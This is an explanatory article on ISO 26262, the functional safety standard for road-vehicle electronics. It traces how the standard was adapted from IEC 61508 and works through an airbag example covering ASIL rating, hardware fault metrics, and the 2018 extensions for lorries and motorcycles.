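# ISO 26262: how the car industry adapted IEC 61508, and how the standard is built

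## Why the car industry wrote its own version of IEC 61508

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic (E/E) systems in road vehicles. These systems include power steering, brake control, engine management and airbags, together with their software. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published most of the first edition in November 2011 and a second edition, in twelve parts, in December 2018. The standard adapts IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published between 1998 and 2000 for safety-related electronics in any industry.

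The IEC designates IEC 61508 a "basic safety publication", meaning that each industry should build its own standard on top of it, and several did. *Herausforderungen der Funktionalen Sicherheit im Automobilbereich* (Schlummer, 2014) lists versions for the process industry, nuclear power, railways and farm machinery alongside the one for cars. A car version was therefore always likely, but much of the generic text had to change, mostly because it was written with industrial plant in mind.

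### Functional safety and the two kinds of failure

In ISO 26262, functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The term covers a brake controller that locks a wheel because a sensor has sent it a false speed, but not a bald tyre, which is dangerous without any electronic malfunction.

Engineers divide malfunctions by their cause. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time but follows a probability distribution. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012) attributes the underlying faults to physical processes such as wear, degradation and environmental stress. For example, a solder joint may crack after many cold mornings. Engineers can't predict which car this will happen in, but with data on enough joints they can state a failure rate.

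A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the specification or the design, and only changing the design or process removes it. All software failures are systematic. Code does not wear, corrode or age, as British engineers pointed out in the guidelines that became ISO's *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software* (2000).

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a sensor channel is out of action one time in a thousand, two such channels that fail independently will both be out one time in a million, so duplicating the hardware makes the system much safer. But if both channels run the same faulty program, they fail together whenever it receives an input it cannot handle, and the second channel adds no protection against that fault. Ross (2016) recalls in *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* that in the early 1990s redundancy was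 the only known answer to demands for higher safety. IEC 61508 added a safety lifecycle, an ordered set of activities from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning, meant to catch the errors that duplication leaves in place.

### How IEC 61508 treats a plant

When Ross began work in 1992, plant engineering was still dominated by the disasters at Seveso and Bhopal, where chemical plants had released poison. IEC 61508 came from plant engineering, and Schlummer finds that much of its content and wording reflects that origin.

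When a control system regulates the pressure in a chemical reactor, the reactor is the equipment under control, meaning the plant or machine whose hazards the safety-related systems must reduce. Engineers first analyse its hazards, including those the control system can cause. One hazard is that the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. They can fit a mechanical safety valve or build a containment around the plant. They can also add a separate electronic protection system, with its own pressure sensor and logic, that shuts off the feed when the pressure passes a limit. The engineers designate this shutoff as a safety function.

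If the control system lets the pressure run away once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate a burst vessel no more than once in 5,000 years, the protection system may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. If a safety valve independently prevents a burst in nine out of ten runaways, the protection system may fail up to once in every 50 times.

IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. It has one scale for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year and another for those it needs more often or all the time.

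| Level | Rarely needed: failures per demand | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

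The reactor's shut-off function needs SIL 2 without the safety valve and SIL 1 with it. The calculation works because the engineers can treat the protection system as separate from the rest of the plant and consider only how often it fails to act when something goes wrong elsewhere in the plant.

### A car beside the plant

*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), a guideline volume of ISO 26262, explains in clause 4.1 why the drafters could not apply IEC 61508 directly. The clause keeps nearly all the reasoning of the 2012 edition. Its first reason is that engineers cannot always separate control from protection in automotive systems, because a vehicle's safety depends on how the control systems themselves behave.

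Electric power steering illustrates this, though the clause gives no example here. A sensor measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, a controller calculates how much assistance to give, and a motor supplies it. If the controller commands a turn the driver did not ask for, the car leaves its lane. A plant engineer would add a second system to monitor the first and shut the process down if it failed. In a car, that second system could cut the motor, but the driver would then lose assistance, perhaps halfway round a bend. If the car had no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, the driver would lose the steering altogether. Brakes are a harder case, because a protection system has no single state that is always safe to put them in. Full braking is dangerous on a motorway, and no braking is dangerous at a junction. The occupants' safety therefore depends on the ordinary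 controller working correctly.

This is a difference of degree. IEC 61508 does let a plant engineer build safety functions into the plant's control system, and cars do have systems that resemble plant protection, such as airbags, which wait for years and act only on demand. But building safety functions into the control system is normal in a car and awkward in a plant, so ISO changed the starting point. Engineers using ISO 26262 don't first have to decide which equipment is the protection system. They begin with the hazardous events that a malfunction could produce, set a safety goal for each one that ordinary quality processes cannot deal with, and derive hardware and software requirements from those goals.

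IEC 61508 is for systems that engineers build singly or in small numbers. They build and test the system, install it in the plant, and then carry out safety validation, the final check that it makes the plant safe. Carmakers can't do this with each car off a production line, so ISO put validation before the release for series production, which changes the order of the whole lifecycle. ISO also added requirements for production, which IEC 61508 lacks, in Part 7.

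The consequences of that release grow with the number of cars built. A function that fails dangerously once in 100 million hours, the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, would fail once in more than 11,000 years in a single plant running day and night. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, run for a total of 300 million hours, so their maker should expect about three failures each year. The risk to any one driver is still tiny. The design error behind a systematic failure, however, is in every car by the time anyone finds it. In one of Schlummer's examples, Toyota recalled 1.9 million Prius cars in February 2014 because a software problem could overload the hybrid system's electronics under repeated hard acceleration.

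IEC 61508 also has no specific requirements for managing development across several organisations. The car industry needs them because a car's brake system may come from a manufacturer, a supplier, and that supplier's own suppliers. ISO 26262 requires a Development Interface Agreement between customer and supplier, which settles, among other things, which documents the supplier must hand over and how the customer will assess them. The agreement is needed because only someone who sees the complete system in the vehicle (the "item", in the standard's vocabulary) can judge whether it is safe, and a supplier who makes one element can't. *Implementation of requirements from ISO 26262 in the development of E/E components* (Dold, 2008) describes pilot projects at Daimler that compared the company's practice with a draft of the standard. Internal quality rules already met many of the requirements,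 but the agreement with suppliers was among the processes that Daimler still had to adapt.

IEC 61508 also contains no binding scheme for rating hazards. Schlummer names several methods that engineers may use to arrive at a SIL, including a risk matrix and a risk graph. Because one supplier sells to many car makers, the car industry has more reason than a single plant operator to want everyone to rate the same hazard in the same way, and ISO made one scheme compulsory. Under it, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how probable it is that people are exposed to the situation, and whether somebody can still control the outcome.

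The last two are included because a hazard on the road often causes no harm. ISO gives the example of a car that "bucks", or jerks suddenly, as it starts to cross an intersection. The same jerk in an empty car park would hurt nobody, and even at the intersection the driver may manage to stop or pull clear. In the 2012 text, the question was whether the persons at risk could take steps to control the outcome. In the 2018 text, it is whether "the involved people" can, which better fits cases where a pedestrian's life depends on the driver's reaction.

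Clause 4.1 mentions development methods more briefly. ISO adapted its hardware and software requirements to the state of the art in the car industry. It also attaches goals to the methods it lists, so a maker may use a listed method or argue that another reaches the same goal. For example, in the draft that Dold presented, a team could check a software architecture by inspection or by a less formal walkthrough. The draft strongly recommended inspection at every level of risk and had no recommendation for walkthroughs at the two strictest levels. Daimler kept the inspections. ISO's 2012 edition contrasted this freedom with IEC 61508, which prescribes specific methods and requires a detailed rationale for any alternative. The difference seems small, since both standards accept a substitute with a written justification, and the 2018 edition omits the comparison.

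The change from SIL to ASIL (automotive safety integrity level) also changed what the level means. A SIL is a range of failure probabilities, but engineers cannot calculate the probability of an undiscovered software bug from component failure rates. In a passage quoted in the 2012 edition of Part 10, the IEC accepts that engineers can quantify "only with respect to the hardware safety integrity" whether they have met a target, and must rely on qualitative techniques and judgement for systematic failures. ISO therefore uses the ASIL mainly to determine which requirements a development team must fulfil to avoid systematic failures. Numerical targets remain for random hardware failures, but they follow from the level and do not define it. The two scales therefore have no exact conversion, even though each has four steps.

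### From the MISRA guidelines to publication

Car engineers had made some of these arguments before IEC 61508 existed. In the early 1990s the British government's SafeIT research programme funded a consortium called the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), whose eight controlling members included Ford, Jaguar, Rover and Lucas Electronics. In November 1994 it published *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software*, which MISRA describes as the car industry's first approach to functional safety. *Automotive Software Engineering Using the MISRA Guidelines* (Ward and Kendall, 2000) reports that the guidelines already covered safety analysis and the use of safety integrity levels. The consortium also noted that cars are produced in high volumes, that their maintenance is uncertain, and that drivers have little training compared with other users of computer-based products.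 It concluded from the lack of training that automotive software must take account of whether the driver can still control the vehicle when it manages failures. Controllability later became one of ISO 26262's three rating factors.

The consultancy Phaedsys describes the guidelines as a bridge until IEC 61508 arrived, with an intended life of ten years. ISO adopted them almost unchanged in November 2000 as ISO/TR 15497. "TR" stands for "technical report", a purely informative document that a committee can pass by simple majority. A full international standard needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote.

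The push for a full standard came from Germany. Ross, who took part in the work from 2004, writes that German car makers took notice when IEC 61508 became a German standard, DIN EN 61508, in 2001. Ross may mean the European date, since Schlummer writes that the European standards body ratified the text in July 2001 and the German version followed in November 2002. The VDA, the association of the German car industry, exchanged letters with the technical inspection bodies known as TÜV. This led to a working group, AK16, within FAKRA, a German committee of experts from vehicle manufacturers and equipment suppliers. According to Schlummer, BMW was the first to consider a separate car standard, in 2002, and AK16 started work in 2003.

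In 2004 the group drew up the first structures of what became ISO 26262 and approached standards committees in other countries, working out concrete parameters with the French in particular. The project then moved to ISO, where a new working group, WG16, took it over. WG16 first met in Berlin from 31 October to 2 November 2005. France and Germany sent the largest delegations, and Japan, the United States, Sweden and Britain also took part. Until then people had called the draft the "FAKRA-Norm". Ross's English foreword gives the year of the meeting as 2015, but this must be a misprint, because the same paragraph has the standard appearing in 2011. The foreword to the German original, *Funktionale Sicherheit im Automobil*, gives 2005, and Schlummer separately dates the first session to October and November 2005.

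Car makers had to keep building electronics while they waited for their own standard. Slides by the inspection company TÜV SÜD (2006) show IEC 61508 as the generic standard in force that March and the FAKRA draft as not yet available. That April, Ward and Rivett's (2006) *Applying the MISRA Safety Analysis Guidelines in the Management of Functional Safety* offered British engineers a lifecycle that suited cars and was consistent with IEC 61508.

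WG16 had a working draft by December 2006, when its convenor presented the overview that appears in Kugler Maag Cie's *Automotive SPICE and ISO/CD 26262* (2009). Schlummer dates the committee draft to 2007 and the draft international standard, which was open for comment, to 2009. More than 80 companies and institutions from ten countries contributed to the standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011) is dated 15 November 2011 on its title page. Part 10, the guideline volume with the comparison to IEC 61508, came out later, on 1 August 2012, because the comments on it took longer to work through.

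*Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012) called ISO 26262 the first comprehensive standard for safety-related automotive systems made of electrical, electronic and software elements. The paper was presented at a meeting of American government and industry engineers in January 2012, about two months after the standard's main parts appeared. MISRA had published guidelines 17 years before ISO 26262, but those were for software.

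### Whether makers have to follow it

Like other ISO standards, ISO 26262 is voluntary, although a law or a contract can oblige a car maker to use it. A study of vehicle electronics by the US National Academies, written while the final draft was out for ballot, described the pending standard as a voluntary guide for manufacturers and suppliers as they devised and followed their own processes for identifying, prioritising and minimising risks. The study described the standard's use and influence as uncertain, and noted that litigation already gave manufacturers a strong interest in safe electronics.

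Dold told an industry forum in May 2008 that Daimler would have to apply the standard to every new car platform once ISO published it, because German law requires car makers to develop safe cars according to the state of the art. The argument is that a published international standard is good evidence of the state of the art, so a manufacturer that ignored it would struggle to defend itself in court after an accident. Schlummer also lists a common yardstick for product liability among the standard's aims. Neither statement is a legal ruling, and Dold was describing Daimler's reading of its obligations three years before the final text existed. But Daimler took that reading seriously enough that it was already testing its development projects against the drafts.

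## An airbag system followed through the twelve parts

In the second edition, Parts 2 to 9 and Part 12 set requirements, Part 1 defines the terms they use, and Parts 10 and 11 only give guidance.

- Part 1, Vocabulary: definitions of terms such as item, element and ASIL.
- Part 2, Management of functional safety: requirements for planning, responsibilities and independent review.
- Part 3, Concept phase: requirements for defining the item, rating its hazards and deciding in outline how to prevent them.
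- Part 4, Product development at the system level: requirements for system design and, later, for integration, testing and safety validation.
- Part 5, Product development at the hardware level: requirements for designing circuits and calculating how they fail.
- Part 6, Product development at the software level: requirements for designing, writing and testing code.
- Part 7, Production, operation, service and decommissioning: requirements that apply from the factory to the scrapyard.
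- Part 8, Supporting processes: requirements for work that runs alongside every phase, such as change management and agreements with suppliers.
- Part 9, ASIL-oriented and safety-oriented analyses: requirements for dividing a safety requirement between redundant elements and checking that they are independent.
- Part 10, Guidelines on ISO 26262: guidance only, with explanations and examples.
- Part 11, Guidelines on application to semiconductors: guidance only.
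- Part 12, Adaptation for motorcycles: requirements that replace some of those in the other parts.

ISO arranged Parts 3 to 7 around a V-model. Specification and design go down the left side, from the whole car to individual circuits and pieces of code. Integration and testing go up the right side, where engineers check the result at each level against the specification for that level. Part 3 is at the top left, Part 4 covers both arms, Parts 5 and 6 form two smaller Vs at the bottom, and Part 7 begins where the right arm ends.

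In Part 10, ISO illustrates the way down the V with a few short statements about an airbag. *Safety Analysis of an Airbag System using Probabilistic FMEA*, by Aljazzar, Fischer and colleagues, describes a real airbag system that closely matches ISO's sketch. They studied it with its maker, the supplier TRW Automotive, while ISO 26262 was still a draft.

### Defining the item

Work under Part 3 begins with a document called the item definition. *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues, 2021) quotes the formal 2018 definition of an item: a system, or a combination of systems, "that implements a function or part of a function at the vehicle level" and to which engineers apply ISO 26262. An airbag's control unit is therefore only an element of the item. The item also includes the crash sensors and the igniter, because the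 control unit can't protect anybody without them.

The first edition of Part 3 requires the document to record the item's purpose and operating modes, the conditions it must work in, the laws and standards that apply, and what engineers already know about the failures of similar items. The document must also define the item's boundary by naming the elements inside it, what they need from the rest of the car, and what the rest of the car needs from them. A short version for a front airbag might look like this. The modes and interfaces are invented for illustration, and most of the rest comes from the TRW system.

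| What the definition records | Entry for a front airbag |
|---|---|
| Function | Fire within 45 milliseconds in a crash that requires the airbag, and at no other time |
| Operating modes | Self-test at start-up; ready; fault (firing disabled, warning lamp on) |
| Elements inside the boundary | Two accelerometers, two microcontrollers, a power transistor, a firing chip, the igniter and the airbag |
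| Interfaces | Battery supply; warning lamp; crash signal to the door locks |
| Operating conditions | Heat, cold, vibration, electromagnetic interference |
| Situations that affect the function | Driving over a kerb or fast round a roundabout, which causes high acceleration without a crash |
| Known hazards | Firing without a crash; firing late or not at all in a crash |

### Rating the hazard

The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers combine each hazard with a driving situation to get a hazardous event. Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a dark, winding country road, and says the design of the lights is irrelevant at this stage. This prevents circular reasoning, in which a team rates a hazard as minor because of a safeguard and then builds the safeguard carelessly because the hazard was rated minor.

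For the airbag, one hazardous event is that it fires while the car is travelling at speed on a main road. Engineers rate the event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive. Aljazzar and colleagues note that a driver may lose control when an airbag fires without a crash, and at speed that can kill, so the rating is S3.
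- Exposure runs from E1, a situation that hardly ever arises, to E4, one that takes up more than 10% of driving time. Driving at speed on main roads is E4 for most people.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could. With a bag suddenly inflating in front of the driver, C3 is a reasonable rating.

These reasons are illustrative. The ASIL then follows from a table in Part 3. For events rated S3, it reads:

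| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| E2 | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| E3 | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |
| E4 | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

The airbag event is in the bottom right corner of the table, at ASIL D. If tests showed that 95% of drivers could keep the car in its lane, controllability would drop to C2 and the event to ASIL C. Lowering the severity or the exposure by one step would have the same effect. Adding the three digits gives the same result as the table: a sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

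Only one of the 36 combinations, S3, E4 and C3, gives ASIL D, so anyone who assigns that level to unintended deployment has implicitly chosen those ratings. Aljazzar and colleagues assign it and say the draft standard required it for new airbags. Under the published standard, whoever carries out the HARA decides the rating. Semiconductor Engineering's *Is Your Functional Safety An Afterthought?* also assigns ASIL D to unintended deployment. It assigns only ASIL A to the opposite failure, an airbag that fails to deploy in a crash, because drivers are rarely in a crash. The article promotes a chip-analysis tool, but its result matches the table, in which S3, E1 and C3 give ASIL A.

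Both failures can kill, but one is rated D and the other A because exposure measures how often the driving situation occurs, and an airbag that fires by itself can do so on any journey. Exposure does not measure how often the item malfunctions. In *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System*, Varadarajan, Oosthoek and colleagues (2016) rated unintended acceleration by a cruise control at ASIL C, mostly because cars spend so much time on highways and city roads. They argued that engineers should also consider how rarely the triggering fault occurs, because otherwise makers pay for tests and safeguards they don't need.

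But counting the rarity of the fault would make the rating depend on the design, and nobody knows the fault rate yet because the system hasn't been designed. Varadarajan and colleagues also warn against describing situations too finely. An analyst who replaces "driving on a main road" with "driving on a wet main road at night near a bend" can move the exposure from E4 to E2, and the event from ASIL D to ASIL B, without making the car any safer.

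### From the safety goal to the circuit

The team derives a safety goal from the hazardous event. In ISO's example, the goal is that the airbag deploys only when a crash requires it. If several hazardous events lead to the same goal, the goal takes the highest ASIL among them, so this one carries ASIL D. A second goal, that the airbag deploys when the occupants need it, would carry ASIL A under Semiconductor Engineering's rating.

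The functional safety concept states what the item must do to meet the goal, without choosing the technology. For the airbag, ISO suggests a redundant function that checks whether the vehicle is in a collision. This requirement inherits ASIL D from the goal. The concept also covers how the item reaches a safe state after a fault. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that switching a faulty function off makes the vehicle safe. The assumption suits an airbag fairly well, because a disabled airbag is dangerous only in a crash, and a warning lamp can prompt the driver to have it repaired before one happens.

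The technical safety concept, in Part 4, turns the redundant check into a system design. ISO's version has two independent accelerometers with different orientations and two independent firing circuits, and the igniter fires only if both circuits are closed. In the TRW system, the main sensor measures acceleration along the car and the "safing" sensor measures it in the opposite direction, so a real crash produces readings of opposite sign. A disturbance that pushed both readings the same way would not match that pattern. One microcontroller reads both sensors and the other reads only the safing sensor. If both microcontrollers detect a critical crash, the system closes a transistor that powers the igniter and sends the firing chip an "arm" command followed by a "fire" command.

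Requiring two channels to agree makes the airbag less likely to fire in a real crash. For example, two independent channels might each have a one-in-a-million chance of falsely reporting a crash on a given journey, and a one-in-10,000 chance of missing a real one. If both must agree, the chance of a false deployment falls to one in a trillion, but the chance of no airbag in a crash roughly doubles, to one in 5,000. The trade-off is justified because the ASIL for unintended deployment is three levels higher than the ASIL for failure to deploy. Aljazzar and colleagues likewise set a stricter limit on unintended deployment. They accepted a one-in-1,000 chance that the airbag would not fire in a critical crash, but only one unintended deployment in 100 million hours.

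Redundancy can also reduce the development work. Part 9 covers ASIL decomposition, which lets a team develop two elements to a lower ASIL if they are sufficiently independent and each could meet the requirement alone. For example, two channels at ASIL B could replace one at ASIL D. Two accelerometers that share a power supply might not be independent enough, since one voltage surge could disturb both. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) excludes the requirements on random hardware failures from decomposition, so the airbag's hardware still has to meet the ASIL D targets.

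Engineers then divide the technical requirements between hardware and software. One software requirement is to recognise a crash only after a set number of consecutive readings above a threshold, so that hitting a kerb does not set off the airbag. A hardware requirement might be that the power transistor stays open through the vibration and electrical interference of normal driving. Some requirements need both, such as a start-up test in which the software switches the transistor and measures the result. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2011) makes the people in charge of hardware and software jointly responsible for checking the specification of the hardware-software interface.

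The ASIL affects how thoroughly the team has to work. At every ASIL, ISO highly recommends analysing a circuit by starting from a component fault and following its effects upward. The team can also start from the violated safety goal and search downward for every combination of faults that could cause the violation. ISO has no recommendation for this second method at ASIL A, recommends it at B, and highly recommends it at C and D. A team developing the airbag would be expected to use both methods.

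### What the hardware has to achieve

Part 5 contains the main numerical targets. Two of them are ratios, which measure how well the design copes with faults of two kinds.

A single-point fault violates the safety goal by itself because no safety mechanism covers it. A residual fault also violates the goal by itself, but it occurs in an element whose safety mechanism catches most faults and misses this one. *QuantUM* (Leitner-Fischer and Leue, 2011) analysed the same airbag design with an automated tool and found one fault, a short circuit in the firing chip, that could deploy the airbag on its own and that counting the two switches on a diagram would not have revealed.

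A latent fault goes unnoticed by both the driver and the system, and does no harm until a second fault occurs. If the airbag's power transistor sticks closed, the car drives normally, but only the firing chip now prevents an unintended deployment. The start-up test is meant to find this fault. For ASIL C and D, the 2011 text lets a team set the interval for finding such faults to one on-off cycle of the item, unless the safety concept prescribes another value.

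The two ratios are:

- single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of single-point and residual faults ÷ total failure rate of the safety-related hardware)
- latent-fault metric = 1 − (rate of latent faults ÷ total failure rate without the single-point and residual faults)

At ASIL D, the target is at least 99% for the single-point fault metric and at least 90% for the latent-fault metric. A third target requires that random hardware failures violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. For unintended deployment, Aljazzar and colleagues give the same ASIL D figure and add that airbags at the time had to meet only ASIL B, for which they give 10⁻⁷ per hour. At the ASIL D rate, the probability of a violation during a ten-hour drive is 1 − e^(−10⁻⁸ × 10), or about one in 10 million.

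Suppose the airbag's safety-related hardware has a total of 500 failures per billion hours. To reach 99%, single-point and residual faults may account for no more than 5 of these. Of the remaining 495, no more than 49.5 may be latent. The limit on goal violations is 10 per billion hours, so 5 direct violations still allow some violations that need two faults.

The ratios and the rate expose different weaknesses. A large, complicated design with 5,000 failures per billion hours could reach a single-point fault metric of 99% and still violate the goal 50 times per billion hours, five times the limit. A very simple circuit with 8 failures per billion hours would meet the rate limit even if every failure fired the airbag, but its single-point fault metric would be zero. The ratios therefore keep a team from relying entirely on reliable components. ISO also lets the team skip calculating the overall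 rate and instead judge separately how much each hardware fault contributes to violating the goal.

### Up the V and into the factory

On the right side of the V, programmers test each software unit, then combine the units and test again, while hardware engineers test the circuits. Under Part 4, engineers then integrate hardware and software, assemble the complete item and test it in the vehicle. They might send the microcontrollers a false crash signal from one sensor and check that the igniter stays off.

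Safety validation, at the top of the V, checks that the safety goals are right for the real car and that the car meets them. An airbag could satisfy every written requirement and still fire when a wheel hits a deep pothole, if nobody had considered potholes when setting the thresholds. Test drives over bad roads can find this mistake, which a test against the specification would miss.

Part 2 applies throughout, from the first safety plan to the release for production. It requires a safety case, an argument with evidence that the item is free from unreasonable risk. In the 2012 guidelines, ISO notes that teams often neglect the argument and can present many pages of test reports without explaining how they relate to the safety objectives. Because the airbag has an ASIL D safety goal, the maker also needs a functional safety assessment, in which an assessor reviews the safety measures, documents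 and processes and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. At ASIL B the maker could omit the assessment or carry it out less rigorously. Decomposition does not make these reviews less strict, because they still follow the ASIL of the safety goal.

Part 8 applies throughout. If TRW replaced an accelerometer with a cheaper model halfway through development, change management would require the company to work out which analyses and tests to repeat. Part 8 also covers confidence in software tools, because a faulty compiler can turn correct source code into a faulty program.

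Part 7 applies once the maker releases the airbag for production. The hardware calculations depend partly on the factory. Aljazzar and colleagues assume constant failure rates, although electronic components fail more often when they are new and again when they are old. TRW justified this on the grounds that tests at the end of the production line remove the early failures, and that the late ones occur when the car is probably no longer running. Skipping those tests would invalidate the calculation even if the design stayed the same. Part 7 also covers service and decommissioning, which matter for an airbag because a scrapped car may still contain a live explosive charge.

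### Where the item ends

All of this work depends on drawing a boundary around the item, and that is becoming harder. In his slides *Developments in ISO 26262* (2024), David Ward, who heads functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, asks, "So what is the 'item' now?" ISO conceived the standard when functions such as braking and steering were separate systems, but car makers are now moving many functions onto a few central computers.

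The formal definition still works in such a car, because it defines an item by its function and not by the physical unit that houses it. The difficulty comes from the hardware and software that functions share. Under Part 5, a hardware element whose sub-elements have different ASILs takes the highest one throughout, unless the team shows that the less critical parts cannot disturb the critical ones. If a car maker moved the airbag's crash detection onto a computer that also runs the navigation, it would have to show this "freedom from interference" for the processor, memory and operating system, or develop the navigation's share of the hardware to the airbag's ASIL. Under the first edition of Part 3, an upgrade to a neighbouring item may also change an item's environment, so a new version of the navigation could oblige the maker to reassess the airbag.

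An item can also extend beyond a single car. Kochanthara and colleagues studied platooning, in which vehicles automatically follow a manually driven leader. The follower's safety goal was to accelerate in accordance with the leader, and this led to a safety requirement for the leader's acceleration sensing. They would have missed that requirement if they had analysed either vehicle alone. They proposed keeping an item for each type of vehicle and adding one for the whole group.

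The draft third edition gives the item more prominence, at least in the title of Part 3. *Road vehicles*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a new Part 3 began on 21 October 2024 and that its title has changed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". DIN gives no reason for the change. ISO may only be making the names consistent, since the titles of Parts 4, 5 and 6 follow the same pattern for the system, hardware and software levels. It could also be responding to the problem Ward describes, but the title alone is weak evidence for that.

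## What the 2018 edition added for lorries, buses, motorcycles and chips

The first edition of ISO 26262, now withdrawn, covered only series-production passenger cars with a maximum gross mass (the car plus everything it may carry) of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition covers series-production road vehicles of any mass, except mopeds. Neither covers unique electronics in special vehicles, such as controls for drivers with disabilities.

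Widening the scope took more than deleting the weight limit. An airbag team knows roughly what car it is working on and how people will drive it. But a lorry maker may not know whether a chassis will carry parcels or wet concrete, and a chip maker may not know whether a microcontroller will control an airbag or a window motor. Motorcycle makers know their vehicle, but they didn't think the car industry's levels suited it.

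### Lorries and buses

Lorries often leave the factory unfinished. In ISO's terms, the manufacturer builds a base vehicle, such as a chassis with an engine and a cab. A separate company, the body builder, then adds the cargo box, tipping bed, snow blade or cement mixer that makes it a complete vehicle. Body builders also work on buses, which the standard defines as motor vehicles with more than nine seats, including the driver's.

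*Functional Safety Research Considerations for Heavy Vehicles* (Kellom, Monfalcone and Pape, 2020), a US government study, describes how the heavy-vehicle industry handled functional safety before the standard covered it. The researchers interviewed three manufacturers, three suppliers, a vehicle body builder and three organisations representing users. They did the research in 2015 and 2016, so their account of the second edition is a forecast based on a draft.

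Kellom and colleagues found in interviews that heavy-vehicle companies already practised functional safety without a common standard. Most had their own procedures, which typically began with a hazard analysis. Two suppliers still followed IEC 61508, and suppliers that also sold to car makers already applied parts of ISO 26262. The interviewees described many differences between lorries and cars but few in the safety method itself. Kellom and colleagues concluded that two of the differences, supply-chain relationships and the variety of uses, called for a distinct approach.

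A car maker usually starts the hazard analysis before it engages a supplier, then hands over a detailed list of requirements. The supplier may never learn the full purpose of its component. In the lorry industry, the supplier often develops a product first and then offers it to manufacturers. The lorry buyer chooses the engine, gearbox, axles and brakes, in a specification that can run to five pages and include the mattress in the driver's bunk. The lorry maker then has to make these parts work together safely, even though it didn't control their design. It also has fewer sales to pay for the work. Americans bought about 16.4 million cars and light trucks in 2014, but only 415,000 medium and heavy trucks.

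Ten interviews is a small sample. The Volvo Group was a subcontractor on the study, and many of the published projects the study reviewed were related to Volvo. But two cases that Kellom and colleagues describe suggest that the method carries over to heavy vehicles. In 2012 the Swedish lorry maker Scania built an ISO 26262 safety case for its fuel gauge, which it considered safety-critical because a lorry that unexpectedly runs out of fuel loses its power steering along with its engine. A 2015 student thesis examined Volvo's electronic control of the engine brake and found that it could meet the standard without much new hardware. The thesis mainly recommended adding a second switch so that the system could still turn the brake off after a fault.

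The variety of uses is harder to handle, because it affects the ratings in the HARA. The second edition still rates severity, exposure and controllability, and adds examples for lorries and buses. It also requires the team to consider how a vehicle's behaviour varies with its load, trailer and configuration. A driver who can manage a brake fault in an empty lorry may not be able to manage the same fault with 20 tonnes on board.

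If a team averages exposure over all uses of a vehicle, it can understate the risk to the people who bear most of it. Suppose a maker sells 95 of every 100 chassis as delivery lorries and five as tippers, which spend half their driving time on steep, unpaved ground. Across the whole fleet, driving on such ground takes up 2.5% of the time, which falls in class E3 (1% to 10%). For a tipper driver it takes up 50%, which is E4. If a fault there could kill and few drivers could control it, the team would assign ASIL C using the fleet average but ASIL D using the tipper's own exposure.

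The 2018 edition doesn't cover the equipment a body builder adds to a lorry, but it has to cover how that equipment connects to the lorry. Part 8 therefore includes a process for what ISO calls "interfacing an application that is out of scope of ISO 26262". For example, a crane mounted on a lorry might signal the engine to run faster to drive the crane's hydraulic pump. If the crane's controller sent that signal by mistake in slow traffic, the lorry could surge forward. The lorry maker could prevent this by programming the engine controller to respond to the signal only when the parking brake is on, and by telling the body builder about this condition. Part 8 also includes a process for integrating safety-related systems developed under another standard, which suits suppliers still working to IEC 61508.

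The use of a lorry can also change during its life, and many lorries last 14 to 20 years. Kellom and colleagues mention refuse trucks that become delivery trucks, and long-distance lorries that move to regional work. A hazard analysis based on the first owner's routes may therefore be wrong for the second owner's, and the original maker may never learn of the change.

### Motorcycles

In 2015, before ISO 26262 covered motorcycles, ISO published a separate document on their functional safety, ISO/PAS 19695. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The motorcycle document's approach went into Part 12 of the 2018 edition.

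Part 12 replaces only the requirements that have to differ for motorcycles. It has its own clauses on safety culture, independent review, the HARA, vehicle testing and safety validation, but the hardware and software requirements of Parts 5 and 6 still apply. ISO (2022) later published a technical report, ISO/TR 3152, that lists the differences between Part 12 and Parts 2, 3 and 4 and explains the intention behind them, presumably because motorcycle engineers had found it awkward to work from two sets of clauses at once.

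A motorcycle team rates severity, exposure and controllability as a car team does, but the result is a motorcycle safety integrity level (MSIL). The team then converts the MSIL to an ASIL one step lower to find which requirements apply.

| Ratings for a hazardous event | Car | Motorcycle | Requirements the motorcycle must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, E4, C3 | ASIL D | MSIL D | ASIL C |
| S3, E4, C2 | ASIL C | MSIL C | ASIL B |
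| S3, E4, C1 | ASIL B | MSIL B | ASIL A |
| S3, E3, C1 | ASIL A | MSIL A | QM |

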